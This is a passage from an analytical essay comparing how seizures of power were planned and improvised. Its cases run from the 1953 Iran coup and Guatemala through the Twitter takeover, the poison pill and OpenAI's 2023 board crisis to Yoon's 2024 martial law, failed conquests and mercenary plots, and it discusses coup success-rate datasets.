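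Several newspapers printed the decree on the morning of 19 August, and groups of the Shah's supporters gathered in the bazaar before nine. Djalili led one group towards the Majlis and encouraged them to burn the offices of Fatemi's newspaper. Koch says wrestlers and weightlifters, probably organised by the Rashidians, drew in more people. He writes that a famous strongman, Shaban Jafari, led them, though Jafari later said he was in prison until that afternoon. Soldiers fired over the crowd but seemed unwilling to shoot at it. Then officers who had been in the original plot brought out tanks and trucks, and at about half past ten Riahi told Mosaddegh that he no longer controlled the army.

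Soon after two in the afternoon the royalists captured Radio Tehran, and an announcer said that the people had occupied all the government offices. This was not yet true. Army headquarters held out until late afternoon, and Mosaddegh's house until almost seven, by which time he had escaped over a wall. Zahedi came out of hiding and spoke on the radio at 5.25 p.m. as the lawful prime minister.

### What the planners foresaw

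Some of these steps were in the plan and others were improvised. Iranians carried out most of them, regardless of who had suggested or paid for them.

| Step | In the plan before 15 August? | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the decrees | Yes, but planners expected the Majlis to act too | The Shah, under American and British pressure |
| Attacking Mosaddegh in the press | Yes | CIA writers and artists, Iranian editors |
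| Arresting ministers and seizing army headquarters | Yes, but it failed | Iranian officers, working with the CIA |
| Making the decrees public after the failure | No | The CIA station, Iranian agents and newspapers |
| Posing as the Tudeh | Yes, against the clergy; the looting came later | Djalili and Keyvani |
| Demonstrating on 19 August | Crowds yes, but not on this date or in this role | Agents, athletes, clergy and people who joined in |
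| Changing sides in the army | Yes, as a general expectation | Iranian officers and soldiers |
| Capturing Radio Tehran | Agents got the order that morning | Civilians, officers and policemen |

The planners foresaw the main loyalties much better than the order of events, which they got badly wrong. The April study named the conditions under which Mosaddegh fell, and in May Wilber and Darbyshire assumed that the army would follow the Shah if it had to make a clear choice between him and Mosaddegh. Ambassador Loy Henderson and the station had doubted that the Shah would act at all, so that assumption was not simply the common view. Knowing the loyalties helped the planners improvise when the planned sequence failed.

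That prediction was still rather coarse, and some of the planners' other assumptions were wrong. They chose Zahedi for his vigour and courage, but after meeting him several times in July, the station reported that he lacked drive and had no concrete plans.

### The dispute over who decided the outcome

Many historians hold the CIA responsible. MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000) concludes from Wilber's history that the agency planned and carried out the overthrow with some British help. Gasiorowski argues that the documents thoroughly refute exiled monarchists' common claim that the people rose up to support the Shah. He thinks the CIA stage-managed the whole coup after preparing the ground by manipulating politicians and public opinion. Koch also considers the agency's role significant, arguing that no Iranian group could have challenged the Tudeh on the streets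 without help and that nobody would have moved against Mosaddegh without Roosevelt.

The former Iranian diplomat Darioush Bayandor argues that the CIA's operation failed midway and that Iranian officers who opposed Mosaddegh completed the coup while Roosevelt did little more than watch. A reviewer in The Washington Times (2010) found very little truth in this, but Koch, who had access to the CIA's files, supports some of it. He writes that agents helped start the demonstrations, which then grew spontaneously and surprised even Roosevelt, who had neither the money nor the people to organise those in distant cities. He also cites a former CIA officer who doubts that the coup could have succeeded without Ayatollahs Kashani and Behbehani.

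All these witnesses had something to gain. CIA officers wanted credit for a victory, monarchists wanted the Shah to owe his throne to his people, and Mosaddegh's supporters had reason to blame foreigners for his fall. Wilber admits that nobody will ever know how much of the activity on the 19th came from the agents' efforts. CIA headquarters received only two cables about it that day.

Koch argues that Iranians could not have managed alone, and cites the failed attempt of 15 August as an example of how a purely Iranian operation would have gone. This is weak evidence, because the CIA had planned that attempt and Carroll had coached the officers. Bayandor's argument understates the CIA's role. Roosevelt had spent two weeks pressing the Shah for the decrees, his station hid Zahedi, and its agents were in the crowd from the morning on. The CIA did the most to create the crisis, but the outcome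 depended mainly on Iranian soldiers and civilians, who could have stayed at home or supported Mosaddegh.

### What the planners had seen before

The CIA already knew how to run a press campaign. In 1948 it had secretly funded the Christian Democrats and spread propaganda to keep the Communists from winning the Italian election. From 1949 it had worked with the British to send exiles into Albania to start a revolt, but the Albanian police caught or killed most of them. Frank Wisner oversaw the Albanian operation and was Roosevelt's superior. The planners certainly knew of this work, but Wilber doesn't cite it as a model, so it is middle-grade evidence of borrowing.

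Stephen Meade links the Iranian coup to an earlier one in Syria. In 1949, as an American military attaché in Damascus, he repeatedly met Colonel Husni al-Za'im, who then overthrew the government. Historians disagree about how much Meade helped him. In July 1953 the CIA sent Meade with Darbyshire to win over the Shah's sister.

Iranians had more direct experience. The Shah's father had come to power through a coup in 1921, with encouragement from British officers. In July 1952 Mosaddegh resigned and the Shah appointed a successor, but he took Mosaddegh back after five days of demonstrations in which 69 people died. When royalists used a crowd to enforce a royal appointment in August 1953, people in Tehran had already seen demonstrators overturn one the year before.

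### Coups as a procedure and as a coordination problem

In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak describes a coup as a technique that people of any political belief can use. The plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to take control of the rest from the government. They don't need popular support or a large force, since the state's own soldiers and officials do the work. Most of them keep following orders that seem to come from the usual source. Success depends on careful preparation and speed, so that loyal units have no time to react. Luttwak compares his book to a cookery book. It appeared too late for the planners of the 1953 coup to use, but the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte had already treated the seizure of power as a technique in 1931.

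The political scientist Naunihal Singh disagrees about what decides the outcome. In *Seizing Power* (2014) he treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Most soldiers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they support whoever they expect their colleagues to support. A coup therefore succeeds if they all come to believe that it has succeeded. Plotters try to make victory look inevitable, and a radio station can matter more than a tank battalion because everyone hears the same claim and knows that others have heard it.

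Singh interviewed participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and compiled data on attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. About half of all attempts succeeded. The success rate was about two-thirds for attempts led from the top of the armed forces, around four in ten for those led by middle-ranking officers, who typically command units, and less than a third for those led by junior officers and ordinary soldiers. Singh attributes this pattern to senior officers' greater ability to shape expectations. Generals can call meetings and speak for the whole army, while a sergeant usually has to capture a radio station to be heard. But generals also have better information and command more people, so the pattern alone does not prove his theory.

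The attempt of 15 August seems to fit Luttwak's handbook. A small group inside the army tried to arrest the leadership and take over its headquarters before anyone could respond, and failed because it had lost surprise. But Singh's account also fits quite well. The plotters gave up after hardly any fighting, because news of one arrest and the sight of a few tanks convinced them that the others would give up.

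Singh's account fits 19 August much better. Koch describes the Iranian army as accustomed to waiting to see who controls the streets, and Wilber reports that once the royalists had the radio, the provinces went along with them. The announcer's false claim about the government offices is the kind of statement Singh would expect. But his theory leaves out the soldiers' own preferences, which also mattered. Many soldiers seem to have preferred the Shah to Mosaddegh, so they were choosing a side as well as guessing who would win.

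### Guatemala as a copy

Ten months after the coup in Iran, the CIA helped to overthrow Jacobo Árbenz, the president of Guatemala. As in Iran, it chose a replacement, the exiled colonel Carlos Castillo Armas, and used propaganda to separate the army from the government. Its agents ran a radio station that claimed to broadcast from inside Guatemala and greatly exaggerated the size of the rebellion. Castillo Armas invaded in June 1954 with a few hundred men and did badly in most of the fighting. But army officers feared that the United States would intervene if they beat him, so they forced Árbenz to resign on 27 June.

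The coup in Guatemala only partly copied the one in Iran. Guatemala had no Shah who could dismiss the president, so the planners needed an invasion instead. They had a model for the invasion from before the Iran coup. CIA officers had been working on ways to depose Árbenz since 1952, and that year's plan, which the Truman administration called off, already included arming Castillo Armas.

The planners' confidence came more clearly from Iran. In September 1953 Roosevelt told Eisenhower and his cabinet that the operation had succeeded because the army and the people supported it, and he warned them against drawing the wrong lessons. He later wrote that he had turned down an offer to run the Guatemalan operation. Koch thinks Roosevelt sensed that the same approach probably wouldn't work against Árbenz, whose government was much more stable.

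The coup worked anyway, which made the warning easy to ignore. The CIA had asked Wilber to include recommendations for similar operations in his history, and he wrote a chapter on what the agency had learned. Yet Koch says that Allen Dulles, the agency's director, and his colleagues never critically examined the role of luck in their two successes. In 1961 they landed some 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, expecting that something would again save the operation if it went wrong.

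## Two struggles for control of companies: Twitter in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023

Fights over companies usually leave a better record than coups, because the people involved must file dated reports with regulators and, if they go to court, hand over their messages and testify under oath. This makes it easier to see who planned which step and when. In 2022 Elon Musk bought the social network Twitter, whose board at first resisted him. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later.

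### How control of a company works

A share in a company usually carries a vote. Shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A buyer can take over a company listed on a stock exchange by agreeing a merger with the board, which the shareholders then vote on. If the board refuses, the buyer can make a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a set price, or ask shareholders to elect new directors.

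Buying shares quietly first is cheaper, because the price jumps once other investors learn that somebody wants the company. Congress limited this practice in the Williams Act of 1968. Anyone who acquired more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares had ten days to report it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cut that deadline to five business days in 2023.

### Musk's stake and his bid

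The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026) gives a dated account of how Musk built up his stake in Twitter. Around 31 January 2022 his wealth manager told a broker to start buying large blocks of shares but to keep the stake below 5%. The instruction changed on 8 March, and Musk passed 5% on 14 March. He should have reported this by 24 March but did so on 4 April, when he had more than 9%. Between those two dates he spent over $500 million on shares at about $38 to $40 each. On 4 April the share price rose 27%, to $49.97.

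Musk does not seem to have had a fixed plan in January to buy Twitter, since he first told the broker to keep his stake below 5%, though he may just have wanted to keep his purchases secret. By 27 March he was asking a Twitter director whether the director had ever considered taking the company private, in which a buyer acquires all the shares and removes them from the exchange. Four days later he told the chief executive and the chair that buying Twitter was one of his options.

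They offered him a seat on the board instead, and he accepted on 3 April, agreeing to own no more than 14.9% of the company while he served. Boards had been making such bargains with troublesome shareholders for decades. Musk backed out on 9 April, the day his term was due to start, and on 13 April he offered to buy the whole company for $54.20 a share in cash, or about $44 billion.

Musk had considered a buyout before. In 2018 he announced on Twitter that he was considering taking his car company Tesla private and had "funding secured". That plan collapsed within weeks, and Tesla investors sued him, though he won the trial in 2023. For the Twitter bid, he disclosed funding commitments of $46.5 billion on 21 April 2022. He would provide $21 billion himself, and banks would lend $12.5 billion against his Tesla shares and another $13 billion that Twitter would have to repay. The leveraged buyouts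 of the 1980s, such as the $25 billion purchase of RJR Nabisco, also typically put the debt on the purchased company. Musk later dropped the loan against his Tesla shares and brought in other investors.

### The poison pill, a step that somebody had to invent

Twitter's board had responded to the bid within two days by adopting a shareholder rights plan, or poison pill. If anyone acquired 15% of Twitter without the board's approval, all the other shareholders could buy new shares at half price.

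Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $10 each, and a hostile buyer acquires 150 of them for $1,500. The pill lets the owners of the other 850 shares buy two new ones at $5 each for every share they hold. If they all do so, they pay the company $8,500 for 1,700 new shares. The company now has 2,700 shares and is worth $18,500, or about $6.85 a share. The buyer's stake has fallen from 15% to 5.6%, and its value from $1,500 to about $1,030. The other shareholders have gained what the buyer lost. If the buyer keeps buying, each additional share is a smaller part of the company than before.

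Martin Lipton, a New York lawyer, devised the pill in 1982. Bidders then would often offer a good price for just over half of a company's shares and make clear that the remaining shareholders would get less later. Shareholders hurried to sell even if they thought the offer was too low, because they were afraid of getting the later, lower price. Boards could look for a friendlier buyer or go to court, but both took time. Lipton's plan needed no shareholder vote, so a board could adopt it in one meeting.

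Lipton built the pill from existing parts. Companies had long issued rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Convertible securities, which can be exchanged for a company's shares, often had clauses protecting their owners if a merger wiped out that company. Lipton's new idea was to give such rights to every shareholder so that an unwelcome takeover would be ruinously expensive. In Boden's terms this is combinatorial creativity. But it also supports Felin's view of how people find the few useful combinations, because Lipton started from a clear theory of why the bids worked.

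At first it was unclear whether the poison pill was legal. The early version gave shareholders the right to buy the *bidder's* shares at half price if the bidder merged with their company. Household International, a financial company, adopted one in 1984, and John Moran, one of its directors, sued. The SEC took his side. In November 1985 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where more than half of America's large listed companies are incorporated, upheld the plan. The judges reasoned that a device is not illegal just because the law doesn't mention it, and they compared the pill to the protective clauses in convertible securities. They added that a board would still have to justify keeping its pill when someone made a bid.

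In the same year, the financier James Goldsmith got around this version by buying more than half of Crown Zellerbach, a paper company with a pill, and not merging it with anything, which made the rights useless against him. Lawyers then turned to the kind that Twitter later used, which takes effect as soon as a buyer crosses the threshold. Even the pill's inventor had not foreseen this response, and others improved the pill through trial and feedback.

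By about 1990 more than a thousand American companies had a poison pill. The sociologist Gerald Davis found that large companies were more likely to adopt one if their directors also sat on the boards of companies that already had one. Investors later turned against pills, and most large companies stopped keeping one in force. They lost little protection, because lawyers could now supply a tested pill overnight. Hardly anyone has deliberately triggered one. The software company Versata did so at a smaller rival, Selectica, in 2008, and its stake in Selectica fell from 6.7% to 3.3%.

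The pill was a step without precedent, so a planner in 1981 who knew only the record of past takeovers would not have found it. But only one person had to invent it, and five years later any board could copy it, along with the court's reasons for allowing it.

### Musk tries to withdraw

The pill forced Musk to deal with the board. On 21 April he said he might make a tender offer, but he could not have completed one unless the board withdrew the pill or a court struck it down. However, he now had the money, and no rival bidder had appeared. On 25 April the board accepted his original price. Musk had given up the usual inspection of the company's books, and the merger agreement let Twitter ask a court to make him complete the purchase.

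Technology shares were falling, and the price Musk had agreed to pay soon looked far too high. On 13 May he posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until Twitter showed how many of its accounts were fake. On 8 July he said he was ending the agreement, and four days later Twitter sued him in Delaware. Its shares fell as low as $32.52. The board, which had earlier resisted Musk's takeover, was now trying to make him complete it.

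Both sides had earlier cases to draw on. In 2020 the French luxury group LVMH said it could not complete its purchase of the jeweller Tiffany. Tiffany sued in Delaware, and LVMH ended up paying a slightly lower price. But if a buyer went to trial, the court might well enforce the contract. In 2001 the Delaware court ordered the meat company Tyson to buy its competitor IBP. In 2021 Kathaleen McCormick, the judge who now had Twitter's case, made an investment firm complete its purchase of a supplier of cake decorations. The lawyers must have known these cases, which is moderately strong evidence that both sides were following known moves.

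In early October, two weeks before the trial, Musk agreed to pay the full price. He testified that he agreed only because he thought McCormick was biased against him (Poritz and Feeley, 2026, *Musk misled Twitter investors before 2022 buyout, jury says*). The purchase closed on 27 October. Musk dismissed the chief executive that day and about half the staff within little more than a week.

The courts dealt with two of Musk's earlier steps much later. The SEC sued him in January 2025 over the late disclosure, alleging that it had saved him at least $150 million. In May 2026 the agency stopped asking for that money and agreed to settle. *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the judge reluctantly approved the terms on 8 July. A trust that Musk controls pays $1.5 million, he pays nothing personally, and neither admits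 any wrongdoing. The SEC said this was its largest penalty for this type of violation, although it is 1% of the alleged saving. Anyone who had looked up earlier penalties in 2022 could have worked out that reporting late would cost little compared with what it saved.

Musk's post about putting the deal on hold may cost him far more. In March 2026 a jury found that he had misled Twitter's shareholders, and their lawyer puts the damages at $2.6 billion. The Reuters report *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026) says he appealed in November, arguing that nobody had proved the alleged falsehood in the post caused the share price to fall.

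### How OpenAI's board removed Altman

Formally, OpenAI's board had firmer control than Twitter's. A nonprofit controlled the business, so no shareholder could outvote the directors or buy control of the company. A governance expert testified in a 2026 trial that nonprofits have no owners and that their boards may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

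Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from that trial, in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The witnesses had reputations to defend, and Musk's lawyers chose many of the published documents. But the messages date from 2023, so nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome.

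The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. He later testified that he had not really been planning it, because it was not feasible. It became feasible, he said, only after several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. In the autumn of 2023 he sent the three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them go away.

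Toner testified that the board fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight, not for any single cause (Newsday, 2026). Altman told the same court that he believes he is honest and trustworthy.

### Five days in November

The directors prepared the vote carefully but did little to prepare for what would follow. On the evening of Thursday 16 November they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft the next day, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman of his removal at noon. A short public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman, who had lost his board seat, resigned within hours, and several researchers followed.

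Microsoft's lawyers had the papers for a new subsidiary ready by Saturday evening, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 court documents. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed that taking in OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and promised shares would have cost about $25 billion. On Sunday OpenAI's board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and that night Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and key members of his team.

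On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, signed it too. The employees also had money at stake. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), Altman's dismissal had derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Singh's account of coups fits the letter well. Each employee would have risked a lot by resigning alone, but the letter showed them how many others were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere to go.

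On Tuesday Altman was negotiating who would sit on a new board and checking names with Microsoft by text message. GeekWire later published the names. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, and one person he suggested later joined the board. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

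A dismissal had been reversed in a similar way before. In 2014 the owners of Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, fired its president, and employees and customers kept the shops nearly empty for weeks until he bought control and returned. No source suggests that anyone at OpenAI had this case in mind.

### Formal and actual control

The board never lost its legal power. According to OpenAI's own summary, a law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the old one had acted within its "broad discretion", though it had moved hastily and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and legally it could have. But the directors could not order people to keep working for them. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and in the computing power that Microsoft supplied, and both could go elsewhere. If the board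 had held out, it might have kept full control of OpenAI but lost almost all the staff.

The board's legal power still gave it some leverage. Altman needed the old directors' consent to return, so he had to accept an investigation and did not get his board seat back until 2024. The directors might have done better with more preparation. They gave the staff no detailed reasons, while Altman and Brockman, according to reports McCauley received, were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Microsoft's executives had no time to get used to Altman's removal before choosing a side. Sutskever later thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

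Twitter's employees could not have stopped Musk by threatening to resign. He wanted a much smaller staff, no company was offering to hire everyone who left, and the service kept running with far fewer people.

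## Failed attempts that used the same moves, and how often coups succeed

OpenAI's directors lost because people under their authority would not go along with them. Something similar happened a year later to Yoon Suk Yeol, the president of South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024 he declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament. About six hours later he had to call it off. Most of the steps in this attempted self-coup had worked before in South Korea.

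The opposition controlled the Assembly and was blocking Yoon's budget and impeaching his officials. Earlier rulers had dealt with such opponents by force. In 1952 the president ignored the Assembly when it voted to lift martial law, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. In 1972 Park Chung-hee dissolved the Assembly and brought in a new constitution. In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan, who already controlled the army, extended martial law to the whole country. His soldiers killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju, where residents resisted.

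### What Yoon and his minister copied

Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, testified that he had drafted the decree from past martial law documents, China Daily reports. According to his indictment, these included a secret plan that military intelligence officers wrote in 2017 in case President Park Geun-hye survived her impeachment and the protests against her continued. Kim and Yoon also adapted what they copied. In The Asia Business Daily's *At the 4th Impeachment Trial*, Kim recalls that Yoon found the curfew clause outdated, and the final text had no curfew.

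The decree's first clause banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Yoon's lawyers said Kim had mistakenly copied it from a decree issued when presidents could dissolve parliament, a power they lost in 1987. Kim's lawyer denied any mistake. The comparison of the texts in The Star's *Yoon claims martial law decree was ‘miswritten’, ex-defence minister denies it* (2025) counts against Yoon's account, because the decrees of 1972 and 1980 banned political activity in general but did not mention the Assembly. The most plainly illegal words were therefore new.

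The Assembly could end Yoon's martial law by a majority vote of its members, which the president must obey. Chun had faced the same danger in 1980, and his troops sealed the building before the members could meet. He had also arrested leading politicians on the night he extended martial law. The 2017 plan proposed arresting enough members to prevent a valid vote. The Constitutional Court found that in 2024 Kim told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and several party leaders (ruling translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025).

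Chun's censors kept most of what happened in Gwangju out of the newspapers. The 2024 decree put all media under military control, and prosecutors say Yoon ordered the interior minister to cut off power and water to four news organisations and a polling company. Chun later replaced the Assembly with a council he appointed. Prosecutors believe Yoon wanted something similar, because a document for his finance minister mentioned an emergency legislative body. Everyone in South Korean politics knows about 1980, so these steps are at least middle-grade cases of borrowing.

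### The night of 3–4 December

Yoon announced martial law on television at 22:27, after a cabinet meeting of about five minutes at which most ministers objected. Special forces were already waiting, but most of the soldiers did not know what for. From 22:48 their commanders asked for permission to fly helicopters through restricted airspace over Seoul. The officers in charge of the airspace refused several times because nobody would tell them the purpose of the flights, and approved them only at 23:31. The plotters' secrecy had prevented leaks, but it delayed the helicopters by more than forty minutes. Even General Park An-su, whom Yoon had just made martial law commander, said he had not known about the deployment, according to The Asia Business Daily.

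Meanwhile the speaker, Woo Won-shik, called the members to the Assembly. Lee Jae Myung, the leader of the opposition, livestreamed his journey there on YouTube and asked citizens to come too. The police closed the gates at about 23:00, so Lee, Woo and others climbed over the fence. The first helicopters arrived shortly before midnight. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers who broke in through the windows at about 00:35.

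The session opened at 00:48, at about the same time as Yoon ordered two generals to break down the doors and drag the members out. One of the generals, Kwak Jong-geun, later said that he had considered the order plainly illegal and told his troops not to enter the chamber. He had also stopped them from issuing live ammunition to individual soldiers. At 01:02 all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to lift martial law. The soldiers started to leave within ten minutes, but Yoon did not accept the vote until almost 04:30.

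The other steps also went badly. The deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help with the arrests. The national police chief testified that tracking lawmakers' phones required a court warrant, which nobody had, as Financial News reports. The fire service did not cut off anyone's power or water. Some of the soldiers sent to seize the election commission's servers dawdled at motorway rest stops, and others ate noodles in a convenience store. But one unit entered the commission's headquarters, confiscated phones and photographed the computer systems.

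### Why the familiar moves failed

The planners failed to keep the Assembly from meeting, a problem they had anticipated. Kim said he had advised Yoon to mobilise up to 60,000 troops, but Yoon wanted only a small number, and about 1,600 took part. Kim also claimed the troops had not come to stop the vote. The Constitutional Court rejected this, since Yoon had ordered them to drag people out because too few members had arrived to vote.

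The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to public resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out orders passively. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the military's self-restraint was seemingly the only thing that stopped Yoon. That is probably true of the last half hour, because staff with fire extinguishers could not have held off special forces who were willing to shoot. But the soldiers might have behaved differently in an empty building with no cameras. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, think it very unusual that Yoon apparently acted without the support of his own party's leaders.

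It is less clear how long Yoon had been planning. According to his indictment, he raised martial law or emergency powers with Kim at least seven times (The Korea Times, 2025). The head of counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, told an appeal court in September 2026 that there had been no prior planning and that his notes from November 2024 recorded the generals' opposition to martial law (Financial News, 2026). Yeo was a defendant in a related case, so he had a reason to deny any planning.

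The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Lee won the early election that followed. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he has appealed. On 9 July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

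Chun had justified his measures partly by the threat from North Korea. Prosecutors accused Yoon of trying to create a pretext for martial law by sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke the North. A lower court sentenced him to 30 years for this. In the most recent ruling, on 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to 23 years (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). His former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, also received 23 years at his first trial, for helping to make the decree look like a proper cabinet decision (JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* (2026)).

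### Narváez in Florida

Cortés had defeated Pánfilo de Narváez at Cempoala and held him prisoner in Mexico, so Narváez knew at first hand what the conquest of Mexico had brought. In 1526 he obtained a royal licence to conquer the northern coast of the Gulf of Mexico. He left Spain in June 1527 with about 600 people, lost many of them to desertion and a hurricane, and landed near Tampa Bay in April 1528 with about 400. Against the advice of his treasurer, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, he sent the ships along the coast to look for a harbour and marched inland with some 300 men, who never saw the ships again.

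Local people had told the Spaniards by signs that there was gold in Apalachee, in northern Florida. On the way, a chief called Dulchanchellin indicated, also by signs, that he was an enemy of the Apalachee and would help fight them. Narváez could have gained an ally, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala, but he had no interpreter, and by the next day the chief's people had fled and turned hostile. In Apalachee the Spaniards found maize but no gold. Narváez took a chief hostage, and Cabeza de Vaca blamed this for the attacks that began the following day.

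Narváez took a hostage, but the Apalachee fought on. The same move had worked in Mexico and would soon work in Peru, where the captive could give orders to a whole state. Narváez also failed at the most important step, winning allies, largely because he could not talk to them. His men ate their horses and built five boats, most of which were lost at sea, along with Narváez. Only four of the 300 who had marched inland reached Mexico, eight years later.

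Incompetence alone probably doesn't explain this, because Hernando de Soto did little better. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and had seen the most successful hostage-taking of all. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men, and he regularly seized chiefs to obtain food and porters. He died in 1542, and about half his men reached Mexico the next year without having conquered anything. Juan Ponce de León had failed in the same region in 1521, and Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón in 1526.

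Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won, and anyone who studies only them will overestimate how well their methods worked. Kokotajlo claims only that small forces occasionally win, and these failures don't refute that. But he chose his cases from among the winners, so we can't use them to estimate how often such expeditions succeeded. That would require a list of all the expeditions, including those lost at sea.

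### The mercenaries who never reached Equatorial Guinea

In March 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, tried to replace Teodoro Obiang, the president of oil-rich Equatorial Guinea, with an exiled politician, Severo Moto. Mercenaries had overthrown governments before. In 1978 the Frenchman Bob Denard landed in the Comoros with about fifty men and removed the president. Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Dogs of War* (1974) describes a mercenary coup in a country modelled on Equatorial Guinea. Mann had worked in the mercenary business for years and must have known these precedents, but that is only moderate evidence that he borrowed from them.

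His men flew from South Africa to Harare to collect weapons from Zimbabwe's state arms company. The Zimbabwean authorities arrested about seventy people, and Obiang's police arrested an advance party in his capital. South African intelligence had learned of the plot and warned Obiang.

Mann failed at the step of keeping the plot secret. He needed investors, a plane, an arms supplier and dozens of recruits, and each of these added people who could talk. The plotters in Iran also lost surprise in August 1953, but they had friends throughout the army who could try again four days later. Mann seems to have had hardly anyone in the target country who could carry on without him.

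### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. It succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. None of the failures described above would count. A self-coup does not unseat the leader, and Mann's men were foreigners who never got as far as an open attempt. (The coup in Iran does count, because Iranians carried it out.)

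Powell and Thyne compiled the list by checking the events in 14 earlier datasets. They rejected 167 events, mostly plots and rumours, because nobody had openly challenged the leader. This was reasonable, since journalists often miss plots and governments invent them to justify repression. But the success rate they found, about one half, covers only plotters who acted openly.

Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a dataset from the University of Illinois, also includes self-coups and conspiracies. Chin and Wright help to compile a third dataset, Colpus, which also finds that about half of ordinary attempts succeed. The success rate therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

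| Events counted | Period | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt attempts from within the state, without self-coups | 1950–2010 | 457 | 50% |
| Realised and attempted coups of all types | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 54% |
| The same plus known conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 41% |
| Self-coups by elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 | over 80% |

The 41% figure is probably still too high. An earlier version of the Cline Center dataset, which ran to 2023, had 1,000 events. The dataset has since grown by a net 161 events: 29 successful coups, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies. Most of the additions came from checking events that other researchers had listed or discarded, so a more thorough search mainly finds failures. No dataset includes plotters who gave up early and kept quiet about it.

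The success rate also reflects who decides to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that coups are rare and often succeed because plotters mostly go ahead only when they expect to win. If so, the success rate of roughly half describes plotters who expected to win, and a randomly chosen group would do much worse. This selection presumably also affects the success rate of self-coups, whose leaders have the further advantage of starting with command of the army and the police.

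Recent cases can be hard to classify. In October 2025 soldiers took power in Madagascar after an army unit joined protests against the president. In Benin on 7 December soldiers announced on state television that they had removed the president, but loyal troops with Nigerian help defeated them within hours. In January 2026 Burkina Faso's military government said it had foiled a plot, which Powell and Thyne would leave out.

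Officers also seized power in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, the day before election results were due. Some critics suspected that the president had staged his own overthrow to avoid losing, which would make it closer to a self-coup. The Cline Center withdrew one version of its data after a week because it had wrongly labelled this coup a conspiracy. It had earlier reclassified a December 2022 case in Brazil from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. But in 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years for crimes that included attempting a coup in that same crisis.

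### Imitation by plotters and learning by defenders

Plotters copy methods. Kim worked from old decrees, and Hitler modelled his failed putsch of 1923 on Mussolini's March on Rome the year before. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether one coup makes another more likely. In 1975 the political scientists Richard Li and William Thompson found signs of contagion among military coups between 1946 and 1970. Michael Miller, Michael Joseph and Dorothy Ohl tested this again in 2018 with a very large number of statistical models and found little support for it. Neighbouring countries often have coups around the same time because they share problems such as poverty and weak governments.

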